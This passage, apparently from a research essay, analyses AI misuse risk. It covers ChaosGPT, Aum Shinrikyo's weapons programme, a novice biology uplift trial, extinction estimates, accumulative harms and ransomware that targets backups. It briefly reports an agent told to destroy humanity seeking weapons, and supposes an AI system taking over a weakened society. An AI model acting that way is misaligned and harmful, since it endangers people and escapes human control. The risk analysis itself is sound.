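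AI agents could weaken this protection, because an agent can do some of a partner's work without sharing the ideology. A company that hosts the model might notice and report the user, but nobody would notice a user running an altered open-weight model on a private computer.

In April 2023, within days of the release of Auto-GPT, a program that let OpenAI's models pursue a goal step by step, an anonymous user told a version of it to destroy humanity and published the results under the name ChaosGPT. The program searched the web for powerful weapons, posted hostile messages on Twitter and achieved nothing. The episode is good evidence that somebody will try almost anything a new tool allows, but no evidence that they can succeed. It is also only weak evidence that the user intended harm, because typing the instruction took little effort and attracted a lot of attention.

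Some people could also cause a catastrophe by mistake. Torres calculates that if 500 people each had a doomsday button and a 1% chance of accidentally pressing it in a given decade, the chance that at least one of them would press it in that decade is 99%. A misuser who wanted only a limited attack could make such a mistake by using anything that spreads by itself.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the apocalypse and had the money to try. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the cult had to set it off and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

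Writers disagree about what the cult wanted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, write that it sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the aim as an apocalyptic war, and Torres adds that members expected to survive it under the cult's protection. This difference affects which weapons a group would choose, because people who expect to survive have a reason to avoid anything that would kill everyone. RISE, a radical environmental group, had the same reason, since it planned to kill off the rest of humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, triggering an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Any of them could satisfy the fifth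 condition, but only extinction is irrecoverable by definition.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, writes that the cult had impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, and concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people had claimed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government, and finds that repeated failure did not deter the cult. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, use insiders' accounts to describe the programme's difficulties.

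A single failure can't establish how hard the task is. Even a group with a 90% chance of success would fail one time in ten. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the case as important partly because there are so few others. We can therefore learn more from why the cult failed than from the fact that it did. If the cult mainly lacked information, a model could have supplied some of it. If its members could not carry out procedures they had read about, or could not tell why a batch had gone wrong, a model would have helped less, though perhaps not much less if it was good at diagnosing mistakes.

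### One success or many

Crowds matter in different ways depending on whether a harm needs one success or many:

| | One success is enough | It takes many successes |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A pathogen that spreads by itself | Fraud, harassment or propaganda |
| What determines the danger | The few attempts most likely to succeed | How many misusers succeed, and how often |
| What shared methods add | A step that the rare attacker lacked | A little more harm from everyone who uses them |
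| How attackers learn | From rehearsals and partial results | From completed crimes |
| How defenders learn | From failures and near misses | From large numbers of ordinary cases |

An adversarial optimizer keeps the methods that work, so a crowd of misusers can directly optimise only attacks it can repeat and compare. Suppose one fraudulent letter gets replies from 1% of recipients and another from 1.5%. A crowd that sent 10,000 of each would get about 100 replies to the first and 150 to the second, so it could drop the first and start improving the second. Attackers can't compare methods of causing irrecoverable harm, such as the end of civilisation, in this way because they could succeed only once. They would have to choose methods using a substitute, such as a laboratory test or a smaller attack.

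This protects society less when attackers have good substitutes to test on. The Changsha group could test attacks on copies of real security products, and a method that worked on the copies would probably work elsewhere. A small biological experiment is a much poorer guide to a global outbreak, if Montague is right that the hardest thing to learn is how a new organism will spread in the world. A trial attack would also alert defenders.

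### What novices managed in a laboratory

Models do very well on written biology tests, and outperform experts on some, but these tests don't show whether a beginner can use a model's advice at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this question. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

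The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled a workflow that could be put to harmful use. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which allows for either a modest reduction in success or a large increase.

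The main result is less reassuring than it looks because only about four people in one group and five in the other finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had only slightly more than a one in four chance of finding a significant difference.

Small improvements could also compound. If AI really made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success on all five would be about 5.4 times as likely. This compounding is why the number of steps mattered so much in Sandberg and Nelson's model. The trial showed no sign of such a gain in completed workflows, though it could easily have missed one.

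A trial of ordinary novices also provides little evidence about what the most capable person in a large crowd could do. Suppose one novice in 10,000 has enough aptitude to do dangerous work with a model's help. A million novices would include about 100 such people, but the trial's AI group had about a 99% chance of including none.

AI companies' assessments have become more cautious. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reviewed tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and the British and American AI safety institutes up to early 2025. The models performed at expert level on some measures, but he judged that they probably did not yet make biological weapons much more likely to spread. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July OpenAI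 took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions are compatible with the trial, because a company adds safeguards when it can't exclude a danger, and the trial measured what one group of novices did in one summer. Neither the decisions nor the trial is direct evidence about the stronger models of 2026, or about trained biologists, who start with many of the practical skills the novices lacked.

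### From past attacks to extinction

With so little direct evidence, some researchers have tried to estimate the danger from the record of past attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie start from earlier findings that deaths in terrorism and war follow a power law. For attacks with chemical and biological weapons, they take the share that kills more than *x* people to be *x*^(−0.5), so a tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 3.2 times as rare. They then extend the line to extinction:

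1. The share of attacks that would kill more than five billion people is 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 0.000014.
2. At one attack a year, the annual chance of such an attack is also about 0.000014.
3. If one in ten of these led to extinction, for example because society broke down afterwards, the annual risk would be about 0.0000014, or one in 700,000.

Over a century, that comes to about one in 7,000. For war, they use the same method with an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They assume that biological weapons would account for a tenth of the very worst wars and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of about one in two million a year.

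Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this extrapolation naive and offer it as a rough guess. The 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 include hoaxes and threats, and only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anybody, with five deaths. If the power law describes fatal attacks, the rate should be closer to one every 42 years than one a year, which lowers the estimate to about one in 30 million. The article also illustrates the law with Aum Shinrikyo, as an attack with more than 1,000 casualties, but nearly all of those were injuries. Even if we count the injured, the estimate extrapolates from thousands of casualties to five billion deaths, a factor of roughly a million, with no data in between.

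The line may not stay straight over that distance. It could bend downwards because, to kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and escape every countermeasure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe how European diseases killed an estimated 98% of the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, and even this left survivors. The line could also bend upwards because a contagious disease, unlike a bomb or a nerve agent, can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped.

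The result also depends heavily on the exponent. This table repeats the calculation for terrorism and changes nothing else:

| Exponent | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 6.6 million |
| 0.7 | 1 in 62 million |

The total number of attacks is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because AI could also change the exponent, which describes how rare large attacks are compared with small ones. If AI made attacks of every size ten times as common, the exponent would stay at 0.5 and the risk would rise tenfold. If it mainly helped the most ambitious attackers, the exponent would fall, and a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would multiply the risk by about nine even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. If it mainly helped amateurs carry out small attacks, the exponent would rise, and ten times as many attacks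 with an exponent of 0.6 would leave the risk almost unchanged.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons. They also report a 2008 survey at a conference on catastrophic risks, in which the median participant put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2%. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 150 times the estimate from terrorism. The survey was informal and its participants had chosen to attend the conference, so their answers are little more reliable than the power law. The size of the gap suggests that nobody knows the risk to within a factor of 100.

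### Harms that wear down the response

Small disruptions might also build up until civilisation suffers irrecoverable harm that nobody aimed at. Kasirzadeh calls such a catastrophe accumulative, in contrast to a decisive one such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In her illustration, set in 2040, AI has made manipulation, surveillance and insecure devices commonplace and has put many people out of work. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and years of fabricated media have left them unable to agree on what is happening. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

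Kasirzadeh first considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread, but the objection was about recovery, and most economies did recover. Her scenario also involves adversaries, because somebody has to attack three continents' power grids at the same time.

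Bales says more about how recovery itself could fail. His argument has three parts: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will make one another much worse, and the combination could be catastrophic. He describes four ways in which some harms could reduce society's ability to deal with others:

- *Political conflict.* Unemployment and inequality could turn people against their institutions and weaken the state.
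- *Exhaustion.* Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- *Insulated elites.* People rich enough to avoid the harms would have less reason to fix them.
- *Confusion.* Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Exhaustion is the easiest of these to model. Suppose misusers cause 10,000 incidents a month, and a country's police, banks and technicians can clear 12,000. Then a better method spreads among the misusers, raising incidents to 15,000 a month. Suppose also that every ten unresolved cases reduce the number staff can clear each month by one, because victims keep calling and damaged systems slow everyone down. After five months, the backlog is about 18,000 cases. If incidents return to 10,000 a month at that point, staff can just keep up, and the backlog slowly shrinks. If incidents return to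 that level a month later, the backlog has reached about 23,000 and continues to grow, because staff can now clear fewer than 10,000 cases a month.

In this example, society crosses a point of no return even though no single incident is serious and no misuser intends or even notices it. The better method only has to spread faster than the defenders can respond. But the example holds the number of staff fixed, while real governments hire people, change rules and abandon services that cost too much to protect. Bales's argument works only if the harms also stop society from doing those things, which is why he discusses political conflict and confusion at as much length as exhaustion.

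He doesn't claim that this outcome is likely, and he deliberately leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. His routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe are also speculative. Power could become permanently concentrated in a few hands, competing AI systems could make most of the important decisions, or an AI system could take over a society too disorganised to stop it. Misusers would help create the conditions for these outcomes, but governments, companies or AI systems would bring them about. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates scenarios of this kind as highly plausible but sees no obvious path from them to existential catastrophe, except through the spread of dangerous weapons.

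Attackers could also cause irrecoverable harm by stopping people from averting a separate disaster, for example by sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this kind of attack an "existential spoiler". It might take little skill, but the attacker would have to strike when nobody could postpone or replace the mission. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism of any kind is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, and this dependence on timing is one of their main reasons.

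A crowd needs less luck with timing than a lone attacker does. If a critical month occurs once in ten years, someone who attacks in a random month has less than a 1% chance of hitting it. But if 1,000 people each attack once in a random month, at least one will almost certainly hit it. Most of them would still attack something unimportant, so the crowd still has the problem of choosing the right target.

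### When profit selects against recovery

Profit gives ransomware gangs a reason to target what their victims need to recover. These gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them. A company with a good backup has little reason to pay, so gangs routinely find the backups first and destroy or encrypt them. Suppose 10% of victims pay $1 million if their backups are intact, and 50% pay that amount if they are not. Out of 100 victims, a gang that leaves the backups alone earns $10 million and one that destroys them earns $50 million. Other gangs would soon copy the second one. The crowd would then have selected for attacks on victims' means of recovery, even though its members wanted only money.

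This is a serious difficulty for premise 4 of the recoverability argument, that nothing searches for the harms that would defeat the response. But the profit motive also limits the search. A gang gets paid because victims believe it can restore their files, so it gains most from damage that it can repair and the victim can't. It also needs victims with money and a working payment system. Gangs seeking profit therefore have reason to defeat one company's recovery. If the criminals were a single organisation protecting its long-term income, they would stop well short of defeating a whole society's recovery.

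But there are many separate gangs, and each bears very little of the damage it causes, like the fraudsters and their payment system. Companies often depend on the same few firms for backups, insurance and emergency technical support. A gang that breaks into one of those firms can put pressure on hundreds of its customers at once, and several gangs doing so in the same month could overload the remaining firms. This damage would probably still be recoverable. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to a government estimate that Bales cites, and the service survived.

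People who don't want payment can also use methods that criminals have refined for profit. A month after WannaCry, malware known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but it was designed to destroy, and victims who paid had no workable way to recover their files. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence.
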